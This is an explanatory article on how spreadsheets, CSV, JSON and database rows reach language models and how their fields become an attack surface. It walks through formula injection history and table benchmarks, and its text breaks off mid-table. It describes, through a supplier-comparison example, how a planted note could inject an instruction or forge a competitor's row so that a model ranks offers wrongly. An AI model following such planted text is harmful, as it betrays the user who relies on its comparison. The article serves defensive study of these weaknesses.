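# Structured data as an attack surface for language models that read tables and formulas

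## How tables, files and database rows reach a language model

Structured data is data held in named fields with a known layout. It usually comes as spreadsheets, CSV files, JSON or database tables. A field, such as a spreadsheet cell, holds one value, and a record, such as a row, is a set of fields that belong together. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now read this kind of data. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Excel and new financial data integrations* (2026), the company began testing ChatGPT inside Microsoft Excel in March 2026 and opened it to all users, along with a Google Sheets version, that May.

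Much of the data in these fields comes from outsiders, such as customers filling in web forms, applicants sending CVs and suppliers returning price lists. Security engineers use the term "attack surface" for all the places where an outsider can feed something into a system. A field can be part of the attack surface because a spreadsheet program may run its text as a formula. A model may also follow an instruction written in the field, or wrongly treat the text as a separate record or a reliable fact.

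### Fields, records and delimiters

Suppose a buyer at a small firm asks three suppliers to quote for a box of 100 lamps. Each supplier fills in one row through a web form, and the buyer then asks a model which offer is cheapest.

| name | price | currency | note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 990 | EUR | delivery included |
| Birch | 910 | EUR | valid until 31 March |
| Cedar | 1080 | USD | box of 120, not 100 |

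Saved as CSV, short for comma-separated values, the offers become plain text:

```
name,price,currency,note
Alder,990,EUR,delivery included
Birch,910,EUR,valid until 31 March
Cedar,1080,USD,"box of 120, not 100"
```

The commas and line breaks here are delimiters, characters that mark where a field or record begins or ends. Programs exchanged CSV files for decades without an agreed description of the format. The internet memo *RFC 4180* (Shafranovich, 2005) documented the rules that most programs seemed to follow. Each record is on its own line. The first line may be a header of field names, though nothing in the file marks it as one. A field that contains a comma, a line break or a double quotation mark goes inside double quotation marks, and any quotation mark within it is written twice.

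That is why Cedar's note has quotation marks around it. A program that follows the rules finds four fields in the line, not five, and a line break inside the note would not start a new record. The memo is not a binding standard, and Shafranovich warns of "considerable differences among implementations". The memo also describes CSV as "passive text data", which is true only if the receiving program doesn't run the text, and spreadsheet programs sometimes do.

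JSON, a format that web services use heavily, repeats the field's name beside every value:

```
{"name": "Cedar", "price": 1080, "currency": "USD",
 "note": "box of 120, not 100"}
```

*RFC 8259* (Bray, 2017), the JSON standard, defines six structural characters: the two square brackets, the two curly brackets, the colon and the comma. Inside a quoted string, these are ordinary text. A quotation mark inside a string must be escaped, usually with a backslash before it, so that a parser (the part of a program that turns text back into fields) does not take it for the end of the string. The names within one record should be unique, but the standard does not require this, and Bray notes that programs handle repeated names differently. Many keep only the last value, while others report an error or return all the values.

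A database stores each value under its column and row, usually with a fixed type such as number or text. It returns rows in answer to a query, most often written in SQL. Whatever Cedar types into the note column stays there, even if it contains commas, because the database does not use commas to mark where a stored value ends.

### The parts of a workbook that nobody looks at

An Excel workbook is a package whose parts include worksheets, charts, tables and custom XML, according to Microsoft's *About the Open XML SDK for Office*. Someone looking at the screen sees one worksheet, and perhaps not all of it. Rows and columns can be hidden, comments may appear only as a small mark in the corner of a cell, and other sheets stay out of view until their tabs are selected.

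A spreadsheet cell can hold both a formula and the value that the formula last produced. The screen normally shows the value, but a program has to read one or the other. In openpyxl, a Python library for reading workbooks, one setting determines whether a cell returns its formula or the value stored when Excel last read the sheet. Two tools can therefore open the same file and pass different contents to a model, and both may differ from what a person sees on screen.

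### Writing the table into the prompt

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens. A token is a short piece of text, such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer one or a punctuation mark, which the model handles as a number. The full sequence the model has at a given moment is its context, and every model has a limit on context length. Because a context has no grid, a program must first write a table out as a run of text, a step known as serialisation. *LTEM* (2026), a proposal for a new table format, notes that the model must then reconstruct the headers, spans and hierarchy from that text.

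Developers write tables as text in many formats. The survey *Toward Real-World Table Agents* (2025) found that the most common is Markdown, which separates columns with vertical bars and uses relatively few tokens. Developers also use JSON, HTML and plain sentences, one per row. *Innovative tokenisation of structured data for LLM training* (2025) compares these formats and criticises CSV for encoding little structure and for its ambiguous delimiter, since a comma may separate two fields or be part of one.

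Makers of commercial tools seldom document which method they use, as Cheng (2026), in *A Compact Formula-Aware Spreadsheet Abstraction for Large Language Models*, points out. A research team has published its own procedure in full, though. Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues (2026), in *FinSheet-Bench*, tested models on questions about private-equity spreadsheets, and turned each workbook into text as follows:

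1. The program opens the workbook with openpyxl set to return stored values, so every formula drops out.
2. It reads each sheet cell by cell, left to right and top to bottom, and converts each value to text. Hidden rows and columns come along with the rest.
3. Where the workbook has merged cells, the value survives in the top-left position and the other positions become empty fields.
4. It writes each row as a line of CSV, without row numbers or column letters.
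5. It puts a line with the sheet's name above each sheet and joins all the sheets into one text.

Converting a spreadsheet to text removes colours, borders and bold type. In financial sheets this loses information, because bold often marks a subtotal and a change of colour can mark where one fund ends and the next begins. The conversion also makes hidden rows look like every other line, so a buyer who has checked only the visible sheet has not seen everything the model will read.

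Before step 4, the program had an exact record of where Cedar's note began and ended. Afterwards, only a pair of quotation marks in the text marks those boundaries. A parser could recover them by applying the CSV rules. A language model instead relies on what it has learnt from a great deal of text about what commas and quotation marks tend to mean, and it usually interprets them correctly. Cheng, whose company sells a spreadsheet assistant built around this weakness, writes that models count commas and brackets poorly and may return the wrong value when asked for the cell at row 10, column 2.

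The developer must then decide where in the prompt to put the serialised table. The context commonly includes a system prompt, which carries the developer's standing instructions, and a user prompt, which carries the user's request. Ravnik and colleagues put the entire spreadsheet in the system prompt, between a sentence on what the model is analysing and a sentence asking for concise answers, and sent the user's question separately. This did no harm because the data was invented. If the buyer's software used the same template, Cedar's note would appear in the system prompt, where the model normally finds the developer's instructions.

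### Letting an agent open the file

Pasting works badly for large files. The longest text in *FinSheet-Bench* was about 108,000 characters, or roughly 44,000 tokens for OpenAI's models and 63,000 for Google's Gemini. Six of the 24 files were too large for GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model.

Cheng's remedy is to send a summary first. For each column, the summary contains the header, the data type, any formula that repeats down the column, and a few values from the top and bottom. If the model needs more cells, it lists the ranges and the tool sends them. The cells in the middle of a long column may never enter the context.

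A data-analysis agent is a model that answers questions about data by opening files, running code or querying databases. According to the University of Maine System's *ChatGPT*, a guide to the product's data features, ChatGPT reads the first several rows of an uploaded file to learn the column names and types, then writes and runs Python code. OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT* says that the product writes and runs code only for some tasks, and that the Python environment cannot make web requests.

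Qiao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents*, describe the same process as a loop of thought, action and observation. The thought is the model's reasoning so far. The action is a piece of Python or SQL, or the final answer. The observation is whatever the code returned when it ran. At step *t* the model chooses its next move from the history

*h*ₜ = (*u*, τ₀, α₀, *o*₀, …, τₜ₋₁, α₋, *o*ₜ₋₁), with α₋ short for αₜ₋₁,

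where *u* is the task, including the user's question, and τ, α and *o* are the thoughts, actions and observations. The printed output of the code thus sits in the same list as the question, and the model conditions on both.

For the lamp offers, an agent might write a few lines of code that convert every price to euros and sort the result. While that code runs, the boundaries are exact again. The note is a value in the fourth column, and nothing in it can alter the third. But the code doesn't read the notes, so the agent must print them to find out about the larger box. The notes then become text in the context, much as if someone had pasted them there. The results of a database query enter the context in the same way.

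Text that comes back from a tool usually has its own delimiters. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of delimiter in a simplified version of the format that Claude reads. Tags separate the request to a tool from the tool's response, curly brackets separate one record from the next, and colons and quotation marks separate a field's name from its value. A program writes all of these reliably, but the model has to infer them from tokens, which also include the supplier's text.

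Assistants built into spreadsheet programs do not fit neatly into either route. Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel* lists cells, formulas and tab structure among what Claude reads from the open workbook. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets* mentions the prompt, any attachments and "relevant spreadsheet context", but does not define "relevant".

### Prompt injection, and the supplier as attacker

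Prompt injection is untrusted text that makes a model act against its user's intent. Text counts as untrusted if someone other than the user or the system's operator could have written it, whether or not anyone meant harm. Choi and colleagues use "indirect prompt injection" for attacks that arrive through material the model retrieves. They assume the attacker can write to places an agent will later read, such as an email or a product review, but cannot alter the agent, the system prompt or the user prompt.

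Cedar is in this position because it controls one row of the buyer's table and has no access to the buyer's question or Birch's price. Choi and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the layout of the data, and a supplier who has just filled in the form easily meets that assumption.

Anthropic advises people to use Claude for Excel only with trusted spreadsheets, because cells, formulas or comments in untrusted ones may contain hidden instructions. Its examples of untrusted spreadsheets include vendor files, downloaded templates and data imports. The advice is sound, but buyers can hardly follow it when their job is to compare vendors' offers.

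Choi and colleagues attribute the underlying weakness to the agent's context, which mixes instructions and data with no enforced boundary, whereas traditional software keeps code and data strictly apart. They write a call to the model as LLM(*I*, *D*), where *I* is the instructions and *D* is the data. The data divides into a trusted part *D*ᴛ, such as a sender's address supplied by the mail system, and an untrusted part *D*ᴜ, such as the body of the message. An attacker adds text *D*ᴀ to *D*ᴜ. In instruction injection, the model's output is almost the same as if *D*ᴀ were part of *I*, and in agent data injection, it is almost the same as if *D*ᴀ were part of *D*ᴛ.

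Cedar's note can illustrate both, as well as two cases that are neither. If a dollar is worth 0.90 euros that day, Cedar's 1,080 dollars come to 972 euros, more than Birch's 910.

The table's note that the box holds 120 lamps is true. At that quantity, Cedar's price falls to 810 euros per hundred lamps, which makes it the cheapest, so a model that ignored the note would give the wrong answer. A field is inert when its content can inform the answer in this way but cannot change the model's task.

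The note could instead contain an instruction for whoever reads the table to recommend Cedar regardless of price. A model that follows it performs Cedar's task instead of the buyer's, which is instruction injection.

Cedar could instead fill the note with text formatted like another row of the table, with Birch's name and a price of 1,010 euros. A CSV parser or a database would treat this text as one long note, but a model may read it as a revised offer from Birch and rank Cedar first at 972 euros. In this attack, called agent data injection, the model still follows the buyer's request to find the cheapest offer but treats Cedar's text as Birch's record.

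Finally, the note might state that a dollar is worth 0.80 euros, which would make Cedar's offer seem to cost 864 euros and beat Birch's. This is a false value, a wrong fact in a genuine field. Because it contains no order and imitates no row, a model could respect every delimiter in the file and still be misled. Checking the rate against an outside source would catch it. Deleting the whole note column would block the order, the imitated row and the false rate, but it would also remove the true note about the box, and the buyer would pay Birch 910 euros for a hundred lamps that Cedar sells for 810.

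## Formula injection: when a spreadsheet runs a field

Untrusted text caused trouble in spreadsheets years before language models began to read them. In formula injection, a spreadsheet program runs untrusted text in a field as a formula. The attack is also commonly called CSV injection, and *CSV Injection*, a reference page from OWASP, a software security non-profit, describes how it usually happens. A website puts a stranger's text into a CSV file, and someone opens the file in a program such as Excel or LibreOffice Calc.

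With the lamp offers, it would go like this:

1. Cedar types a note that begins with an equals sign into the supplier form. The website stores the note in a text column of its database, where it does nothing.
2. The buyer exports the offers, and the website copies the note into a CSV file character for character.
3. The buyer opens the file in Excel, which applies the CSV rules, finds four fields in Cedar's line and discards any quotation marks around them.
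4. CSV has no way to mark a field as text, number or formula, so Excel works out the type from the characters. Because the first one is an equals sign, it treats the note as a formula.
5. Excel evaluates the formula on the buyer's computer. The formula can refer to other cells, including Birch's price, and the cell displays the result instead of the note.

A text editor would show Cedar's note exactly as typed, and a Python script would read it as an ordinary string. All three programs receive the same bytes, but only the spreadsheet program treats a field that starts with an equals sign as a formula to calculate. Nobody can tell from the file alone whether a field is inert, because that depends on the program that opens it.

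### From the first write-ups to a numbered weakness

*Comma Separated Vulnerabilities* (Kettle, August 2014) introduced the attack under the name formula injection. In its example, a customer of an online shop enters a formula as a delivery address, and an administrator later exports the recent orders. If the administrator clicks on the resulting cell, the formula sends the contents of other cells, perhaps including other customers' payment details, to a server that the attacker controls.

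Kettle also described a more serious flaw in OpenOffice and LibreOffice that let a formula in a CSV file start a program on the user's computer before the warning appeared. The developers of both heard about it privately on 9 July 2014. LibreOffice had a fix the next day, and OpenOffice had one on 21 August. Attacking an Excel user required no such flaw, because the attack worked if the user clicked through Excel's two warnings.

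OWASP's entry divides the harm into three classes that match Kettle's account. An attacker can take over the computer through a flaw in the spreadsheet program, take it over because users ignore warnings about a file from their own website, or exfiltrate the contents of the spreadsheet or of others that are open.

In *The Absurdly Underestimated Dangers of CSV Injection*, Mauer (2017) describes finding the problem through harmless data, after administrators noticed that some exported entries did not display properly. Mauer reported the weakness in every application they had seen that takes input from users and lets administrators export it in bulk. The post also showed that Google Sheets was vulnerable. A formula there could send a row of the table to an outside server without warning and fetch data from other sheets the administrator had permission to open.

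In February 2020, MITRE, an American non-profit, added formula injection to CWE, its catalogue of types of software weakness. The entry, *CWE-1236*, covers products that save users' input to a CSV file without neutralising text that a spreadsheet program could interpret as a command.

Flaws in particular products have their own numbers, called CVEs. Counts of the CVEs that cite CWE-1236 vary by source. Three sites have a page titled *Improper Neutralization of Formula Elements in a CSV File*. In October and November 2026, vuln.today's page listed 278 and cve.yack.one's listed 319. GCVE's page lists 440, but it includes GitHub's advisories as well as CVE records, so some flaws are counted twice. About 300 is a fair estimate.

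None of the 278 flaws listed on vuln.today is marked as known to be exploited. This is weak evidence that criminals have not used the attack on a large scale, because the formula runs on one employee's computer, where the website's owner is unlikely to notice it.

*Comma Separated Vulnerabilities* (Karl, Bettels and colleagues, 2025), which shares its title with Kettle's post, provides the best measurement of how common the weakness is. The researchers wrote a tool that reads an application's source code to find which stored data users can control, then traces whether that data reaches a CSV export. Of 156 open-source Java repositories, 45 contained an application the tool could analyse, and eight of those had a complete path from a user's input to an export. Four of the eight were vulnerable in realistic conditions, where an ordinary user could attack someone with more privileges. The others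 included applications with no separate user roles and cases where the attacker could enter only a number.

Four out of 45 is a low count from a small sample, and it is weak evidence about commercial software. More worryingly, Karl and colleagues also examined four widely available Java libraries for writing CSV files and found that none had any protection against formulas. Developers who use these libraries have to know about the problem and solve it themselves.

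NVD's *CVE-2026-39424 Detail*, an April 2026 entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in MaxKB, an open-source AI assistant for companies. When an administrator exported the chat history to an Excel file, MaxKB wrote strings that began with formula characters into it unchanged. The export was vulnerable even if the language model had no flaw, because the chat log contained text written by other people. MaxKB's developers had already fixed the same mistake in a different export but overlooked this one, which they corrected in version 2.8.0.

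In November 2026, vuln.today listed a case similar to the lamp buyer's. A user with few privileges in the Coupa Supplier Portal could place formulas in tender data, such as an event's name, and the software copied them into CSV exports.

### What Microsoft switched off

The worst outcomes in Excel depended on Dynamic Data Exchange (DDE), an old Windows technology for passing data between programs. An attacker could use it in a formula to start another program from Excel. Microsoft (2017) published an advisory on DDE that November, a month after Mauer's post, but it described an attack through an email attachment, not an export. In that scenario, the attacker would have to persuade the user to leave the protected viewing mode and click through at least one more prompt.

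Microsoft disabled DDE in Word in December 2017 but moved more slowly with Excel. It added settings to restrict DDE in January 2018, stopped newer versions of Office 365 from starting programs through DDE in August 2019, and extended this change to all supported versions of Excel in January 2022 (Microsoft, 2022). Under the current defaults, Excel can still exchange data with a suitable program that is already running, but it does not start one (Microsoft, *Manage DDE and OLE activation security settings in Excel*).

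Recent warnings about code execution therefore apply mainly to old copies of Excel or to copies whose owners have changed the settings. GitLab's *GHSA-xq9m-hmp9-fw87* (2026) covers wger, a fitness application in which gym members could put formulas in their own name fields. It limits the risk of code execution to "legacy Excel with DDE enabled". The NVD entry on MaxKB mentions the same risk without that limit, which makes the flaw sound worse than it is for most users.

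Data exfiltration is now a more realistic danger than command execution. Karl and colleagues compared nine spreadsheet products, counting online and desktop versions of Excel separately, and found that formulas could make web requests in four of them but could run commands only in desktop Excel on Windows. They report that Google Sheets did not make web requests, so the silent leak Mauer described may no longer work there.

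Office blocks external content such as linked images and data connections by default, according to Microsoft's *Block or unblock external content in Office documents*. A bar above the workbook shows that content has been blocked and includes a button to enable it. Microsoft advises users to click the button only if they are sure the content comes from a trustworthy source.

Kettle had already explained in 2014 why such advice fails against formula injection. An administrator who downloads a file from the company's own website has good reason to trust its source, but a stranger wrote one of the fields, and the warning covers only the file's source. Mauer adds that technical knowledge can make things worse, because people who know that CSV is plain text are likely to assume it is harmless.

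### Why escaping is hard to get right

If the website can't rely on the reader's software, it can try to neutralise each field before export. OWASP lists six characters that should not begin a field: the equals, plus, minus and at signs, the tab and the carriage return. Alternatively, it recommends enclosing every field in double quotation marks, putting a single quotation mark before the text, and doubling any double quotation mark in the text.

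The double quotation marks keep a comma in Cedar's note from starting a new field. They don't stop a formula, because Excel removes them before it checks the first character. The single quotation mark should stop a formula by making the spreadsheet program treat the field as text.

OWASP nonetheless calls the attack "difficult to mitigate", and the history of its list of dangerous characters partly explains why. An archived version of OWASP's page lists only four characters, without the tab or the carriage return. In 2017 Mauer recommended putting a tab in front of dangerous fields, as the only method that worked at all reliably. Symfony, a popular PHP web framework, offered the tab prefix as an option from version 4.1.

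OWASP then added the tab, which Symfony had been using as its protective character, to its list of risky characters. Symfony issued a security advisory, CVE-2021-41270, in November 2021. Its software now adds a single quotation mark instead, and does so for fields that begin with a tab or carriage return as well as the original four characters. Developers who had already switched on the protection had to update.

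Even the current rule depends on which program opens the file. MITRE writes that there is "no perfect solution", because spreadsheet products behave differently, and that it is unclear how well the single quotation mark works outside Excel. In 2021, xxgreg pointed out to OWASP that Excel itself strips some of the protective characters when a user saves the file (*Suggested CSV Injection mitigation does not survive saving and re-opening in Excel*).

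Escaping can also damage legitimate data, because negative numbers begin with a minus sign and international telephone numbers with a plus. Suppose the supplier form had a discount field, and Alder entered −90 to reduce its price from 990 euros to 900, below Birch's 910. An exporter that escapes every field beginning with a minus sign would turn the discount into text. A spreadsheet sum can skip text without showing an error, so Alder's offer would appear to cost 990 euros and rank behind Birch's. The exporter could leave plain numbers unescaped, but then it needs a rule for what counts as a plain number in each field.

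The added character also causes trouble when another program imports the file. Mauer notes that a tab is invisible in the spreadsheet but remains part of the value, so the program imports it too. The file's intended use must therefore be known before export. The exporter should escape the fields if a person will view the file in a spreadsheet and leave them alone if a program will import it. Mauer offers no solution for files that must serve both purposes.

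### Who should fix it

Kettle held every application that exports users' text responsible for preventing formula injection, but Google disagrees. *CSV formula injection*, part of Google's guidance for people who report security flaws, argues that CSV files are simply text and that only some of the programs that open them evaluate formulas. It concludes that the fix belongs "when opening CSV files, not when creating them", and Google will not file a bug for reports of CSV formula injection.

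Many others have agreed. Companies that run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, often exclude the attack. In an April 2016 report archived by Openwall (2016), an analyst at the bounty company Bugcrowd sided with Google. *Command Injection using CSV export*, by shahmeerbond, reported the weakness in the Thunderbird mail program, and Mozilla closed the report as invalid. The developers of the wiki software DokuWiki replied to one report that this was "not a security problem in DokuWiki", though GCVE's entry for the flaw still rates it critical. Oracle's *CSV Export Functionality* advises customers to disable CSV export if they consider the attack a risk.

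Turecek, in *Should We Care About Formula Injection?*, collected replies like these and rejected them. One vendor had argued that an attacker could do the same by emailing the victim a malicious CSV file. But the company's own export is more useful to an attacker than a file from an unknown sender, because the victim has less reason to suspect a download from a trusted website, and the export already contains confidential data such as the customer list.

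The argument about plain text is stronger, because fixing a handful of spreadsheet programs would protect the users of every website, while fixing one website protects only the people who export from it. Fixing the spreadsheet programs is also feasible. WPScan's *A Note On CSV Injection Reports*, a policy statement from a company that tracks flaws in WordPress plugins, points out that LibreOffice no longer evaluates formulas in imported CSV files unless the user turns the option on. Mauer also attributed the bug to the spreadsheet programs, but doubted that Excel would change, because it has to support millions of existing spreadsheets.

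A website's developers know which fields strangers filled in, but not which program will open the exported file. A spreadsheet program can detect that it is about to run a formula, but a CSV file doesn't record who wrote the text. Google is right that the better fix for CSV belongs in spreadsheet programs, including its own Sheets. But a website whose customers use Excel today can't wait for Microsoft, and has good reason to escape its exports in the meantime.

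WPScan no longer accepts reports in which the only risk is that another program will run a formula. It may still accept reports of text that breaks out of its field and creates extra rows or columns. In a plugin that copies user accounts between sites, for example, a forged row could become a new administrator. WPScan considers the exporter responsible for preventing this, because the file itself is then wrong and any program that follows the CSV rules will misread it.

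### Sending the command and the value separately

Websites have a much better remedy for SQL injection, a closely related problem. Suppose a program looks up a supplier's price by inserting the name a visitor typed into a SQL command. If the name contains a quotation mark, the database may treat it as the end of the name and read what follows as part of the command. Escaping the quotation marks helps, but the program has to do it correctly every time it builds a command.

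A parameterised query avoids the gluing. The program writes the command with a placeholder where the value will go:

```
SELECT price FROM offers WHERE name = ?
```

When the database parses this command, it determines that the command will search one table for rows with a particular name. The program supplies the name separately, and the database compares it with the stored names without parsing it as SQL. The program doesn't need a list of dangerous characters, and legitimate data stays intact, including names such as O'Brien that contain a quotation mark.

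A parameterised query protects only the database step. It would store Cedar's note safely, but the note could still become a formula when Excel opened the export. It also would not stop the database from storing a false value, such as a wrong exchange rate.

Excel's own file format distinguishes text cells from formula cells, but CSV can't because everything in it is one stream of characters. In a 2026 case, any logged-in user of Kimai, a time-tracking program, could give a tag a name that was a formula. When an administrator exported the timesheets, Kimai wrote the tag name into the workbook as a formula cell instead of a text cell, as its *Formula Injection via tag names in XLSX export* explains. Google's defence would not work here, because the file is not plain text and Kimai itself had marked the field as a formula.

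GitHub's *Kimai vulnerable to formula Injection via tag names in XLSX export* (2026) attributes the vulnerability to a library that silently turned any string beginning with an equals sign into a formula cell. Kimai already had a function for escaping such strings, but one part of its export code didn't call it. One proposed fix was to write every string as a text cell. This works much like a parameterised query, because the program sets the cell's type regardless of the input's first character.

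### A reader with no fixed grammar

Excel is easy to defend in one respect, because it follows rules. Defenders can test which first characters turn a field into a formula, and the list is short, although OWASP had to revise it. Language models have no such rule, so an instruction can begin with any word, in any language, and can appear in the middle of an otherwise truthful note. A leading quotation mark doesn't turn the instruction into text, since everything in the model's context is already text. Escaping the delimiters may not prevent imitated rows either, because a model may read an escaped delimiter as a real one.

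When a company starts using a model to read its exports, its existing protection against formula injection does not cover the model. A field that is safe in Excel may contain an instruction that the model follows. Formula injection also remains a risk, and an assistant that writes formulas into the workbook can introduce it in a new way.

Anthropic's advice to use Claude for Excel only with trusted spreadsheets has the same problem as Microsoft's warning bar in Excel, because it asks the user to judge a whole file. The lamp buyer would trust the export because it comes from the firm's own system, even though suppliers wrote every note in it. Software can treat the notes more cautiously than the column headers only if it has a record of who wrote each field. The website has that information when it exports the data, but a plain CSV file does not preserve it.

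WPScan's distinction also has a counterpart in attacks on language models. A formula that runs resembles instruction injection, while a forged row resembles agent data injection. Correct quoting prevents forged rows in ordinary programs, but both problems remain unsolved for models.

The parameterised query is the hardest remedy to reproduce for a language model. A prompt template with a slot for the table looks much like the SQL command with its placeholder, but the software fills the slot before the model receives the prompt. The database fixed which operation to run before it used the supplier's text, whereas a model determines what to do from a context that already contains that text. The template is therefore closer to the concatenated SQL that parameterised queries replaced.

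## What table benchmarks show about how models read structure

A language model has to infer a table's boundaries from text. If it mistakes Birch's price for Cedar's when every supplier is honest, it is unlikely to keep Cedar's text inside Cedar's row if Cedar is dishonest. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers, have tested this skill for more than a decade. Most also test arithmetic, programming or finance, so a low score can have several causes.

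### From web tables to whole workbooks

WikiTableQuestions is a 2015 benchmark of questions about Wikipedia tables. One table lists sports competitions with their total spectators, average attendance and year, and the question is which competition had the largest average match attendance. A model has to find the right column, compare its values and return the name from the row with the largest. The tables are small: *The Power of Order* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which reuses the benchmark, gives an average of ten rows by five columns.

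In the first SpreadsheetBench (2024), models edit workbooks instead of answering questions about them. Its 912 tasks came from online Excel forums, and its files had about 1.4 sheets on average. SpreadsheetBench 2 (2026) has 321 tasks based on financial reports and company filings. Its workbooks average 11.8 sheets, and the average task requires changes to 593.5 cells. Models have to fill in templates, build financial models, draw charts and repair errors without being told where the errors are.

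The benchmark has two scores. The first is the percentage of cells needing a change that the model gets right. The second is the percentage of tasks solved, where a task counts as solved only if every cell in the workbook is right, including those the model should have left alone. (Chart tasks use a checklist instead.) Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the eight models, with 77.20% on the first score and 34.89% on the second. In financial modelling it scored 89.69% on the first but solved only 34% of the tasks, because a few wrong cells among a thousand are enough to fail a task. These results are from early 2026, and newer models have come out since, so they don't show the current limit.

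In one of its failures, Claude got a workbook's structure wrong. The task was to fill in six groups of empty cells in a model of a bank's finances. Claude's formulas were correct by textbook standards, but their cell references did not match the rows that held the figures in this workbook. Only 4.1% of the cells were correct.

*AIDABench* (Yang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) collects 603 tasks from people's daily work in fields such as sales and human resources. The tasks involve answering a question, making a chart or producing a new file. The model can write and run Python code for up to 20 rounds, and other language models then grade the result against a reference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score, 59.43 out of 100 on a single try and 70.78 when the best of three tries counted.

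Calculation errors made up 67.1% of Claude's failures on the questions, which suggests that losing track of rows was not its main problem. A third benchmark, *CoDA-Bench* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), requires an agent to first find the right data among an average of 980 files. The best agent answered 61.1% of the tasks correctly.

Agents in these tests can run code that keeps the fields separate, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a model follows a table it reads as text. A better-controlled test changes the layout but keeps the facts and the question the same.

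### The same facts in a different order

The order of rows and columns in a table usually carries no information. If the lamp buyer sorts the offers by price instead of by name, Birch still charges 910 euros. Dong and colleagues tested whether models treat a table and its rearranged versions as equivalent. They write a rearranged table as *RTC*, where *T* is the original, *R* reorders the rows below the header and *C* reorders the columns together with their headers. A table with eight data rows and eight columns has 8! × 8!, or about 1.6 billion, arrangements. A question has the same answer in all of them unless it asks about position, such as what the last row contains. The researchers removed such questions, which made up 3% of WikiTableQuestions.

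Ten open models answered questions from WikiTableQuestions and two other question sets, with the tables pasted into their prompts. Gemini 2.5 scored each answer from 0 to 1 against the reference answer without seeing the table. On 500 examples, its scores had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with human ratings.

The researchers tested each model on the original table, one random shuffle and several harder rearrangements. For one of these, they tried 20 random shuffles per question and kept the most damaging. For the hardest, a program searched for the *R* and *C* that make *P*(*A* | *RTC*, *Q*) as small as possible, where *A* is the correct answer and *Q* the question. The program cannot try billions of orders one by one, so it lets rows and columns blend in varying proportions during the search, then rounds the result to the nearest real order. The search needs access to a model's internal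 calculations, so the researchers could not run it on GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5, which they tested only with the simpler rearrangements. The average scores on WikiTableQuestions were as follows.

| Model | Original order | One random shuffle | Worst of 20 shuffles | Order found by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
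| Gemini 2.5 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.61 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.65 | not tested |

TableLLM-8B was tuned for questions about tables, but its score still fell from 0.33 to 0.23 after one shuffle and to 0.16 after the search.

Reordering columns generally lowered scores more than reordering rows. GPT-4o scored 0.91 with the rows reversed and 0.82 with the columns reversed. Dong and colleagues suggest this is because, when a program writes a table line by line, moving a column changes every line, while moving a row leaves the text within each line intact.

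The results for the worst of 20 shuffles probably overstate the effect. A model can answer the same prompt differently on different tries, so the lowest of 20 scores partly reflects that variation, and the comparison has no control in which the model sees the unchanged table 20 times. The single shuffle doesn't have this problem, and it still lowered GPT-4o's score by 0.17 points on tables with about 50 cells. But GPT-4o is an old model, and the study does not show how much of the weakness remains in its successors.

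Reordering would suit an attacker who prepares the whole file. Cedar cannot control the order of the columns, so it could not carry out the search that did the most damage. The study does show that these models, unlike a parser, depended partly on where a value appeared in the text.

### Where a model looks in a table

A language model processes its input in a stack of layers, and in each layer it draws on earlier tokens in different proportions, called attention weights. In *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured these weights in 16 open models, most with fewer than 32 billion parameters. They used 2,000 test items, 500 from each of four benchmarks, and wrote the tables in Markdown.

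The same pattern appeared across the models. Early layers spread their attention over the whole table. Middle layers concentrated on a few cells relevant to the question, such as "China" and the header "Gold" when the question was which nation won the most gold medals. Late layers identified little new information and strengthened the influence of what the middle layers had picked out.

To check whether the pattern affected the answers, Wang and colleagues blocked all attention to the table in one quarter of the layers at a time in five models. Blocking the first or second quarter lowered accuracy by 44 to 65 percentage points. For TAMA, a version of Llama tuned on tables, blocking the last quarter lowered accuracy by only 6.5 points, which fits the idea that it had already located the relevant cells by then. The Qwen models' accuracy fell sharply whichever quarter the researchers blocked,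 so the separation of roles between layers is less clear in them.

A smaller test used 200 questions that only required looking up a value, and measured whether the correct cell was among the 20 that received the most attention in the middle layers. When it was, Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly 65.6% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B 71.2%. When the models answered wrongly, the correct cell was outside the top 20 in 52.8% of cases for Llama and 74.4% for Qwen. Failing to locate the correct cell is thus a common source of error, but almost half of Llama's wrong answers came when the cell was in the top 20.

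Dong and colleagues examined Llama's attention on a single example, the question about match attendance. After the harmful reordering, attention to the name of the correct competition fell to less than a quarter of its earlier level. Attention from the start of one row to the end of the row before it rose by half, although those two pieces of text are unrelated in the table and are adjacent only because a program wrote the rows one after another. One example can't show how often this happens, but it illustrates how a model could assign a value to the wrong record.

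These models treat the bar or comma between two fields as another token, weighted by its apparent relevance. It influences the result but does not enforce a boundary between the fields.

More explicit delimiters made little difference to accuracy. HTML puts a tag before and after every cell, but Qwen2.5 7B answered 62.15% of the items correctly with Markdown and 61.35% with HTML. Llama 3.1 8B scored 56.95% with Markdown and 57.95% with HTML. Both models' attention was more scattered with HTML, perhaps because the tags take up so many tokens. Wang and colleagues did not test CSV or JSON.

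Training had a larger effect. Table-R1-7B, a model tuned on table tasks, reached 82.30% with Markdown and step-by-step reasoning, compared with 67.20% for Qwen2.5 7B under the same conditions.

### Nineteen ways to change a table

Models tested on AIDABench are told in the prompt that "a correct answer exists", but a real spreadsheet may not support one. In *TrustDABench*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what data-analysis agents do when a table no longer supports an answer, and whether they still find the answer when the table supports it in a different form.

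Researchers took questions from AIDABench and from DABench, an older benchmark about CSV files, and changed the data in 19 ways. After seven of these changes, the model should decline to answer or ask for clarification, while the other twelve don't change the correct answer.

| Correct response | Change to the table or files | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Decline or ask | The column that the question needs does not exist | 396 |
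| Decline or ask | Needed values are blank | 282 |
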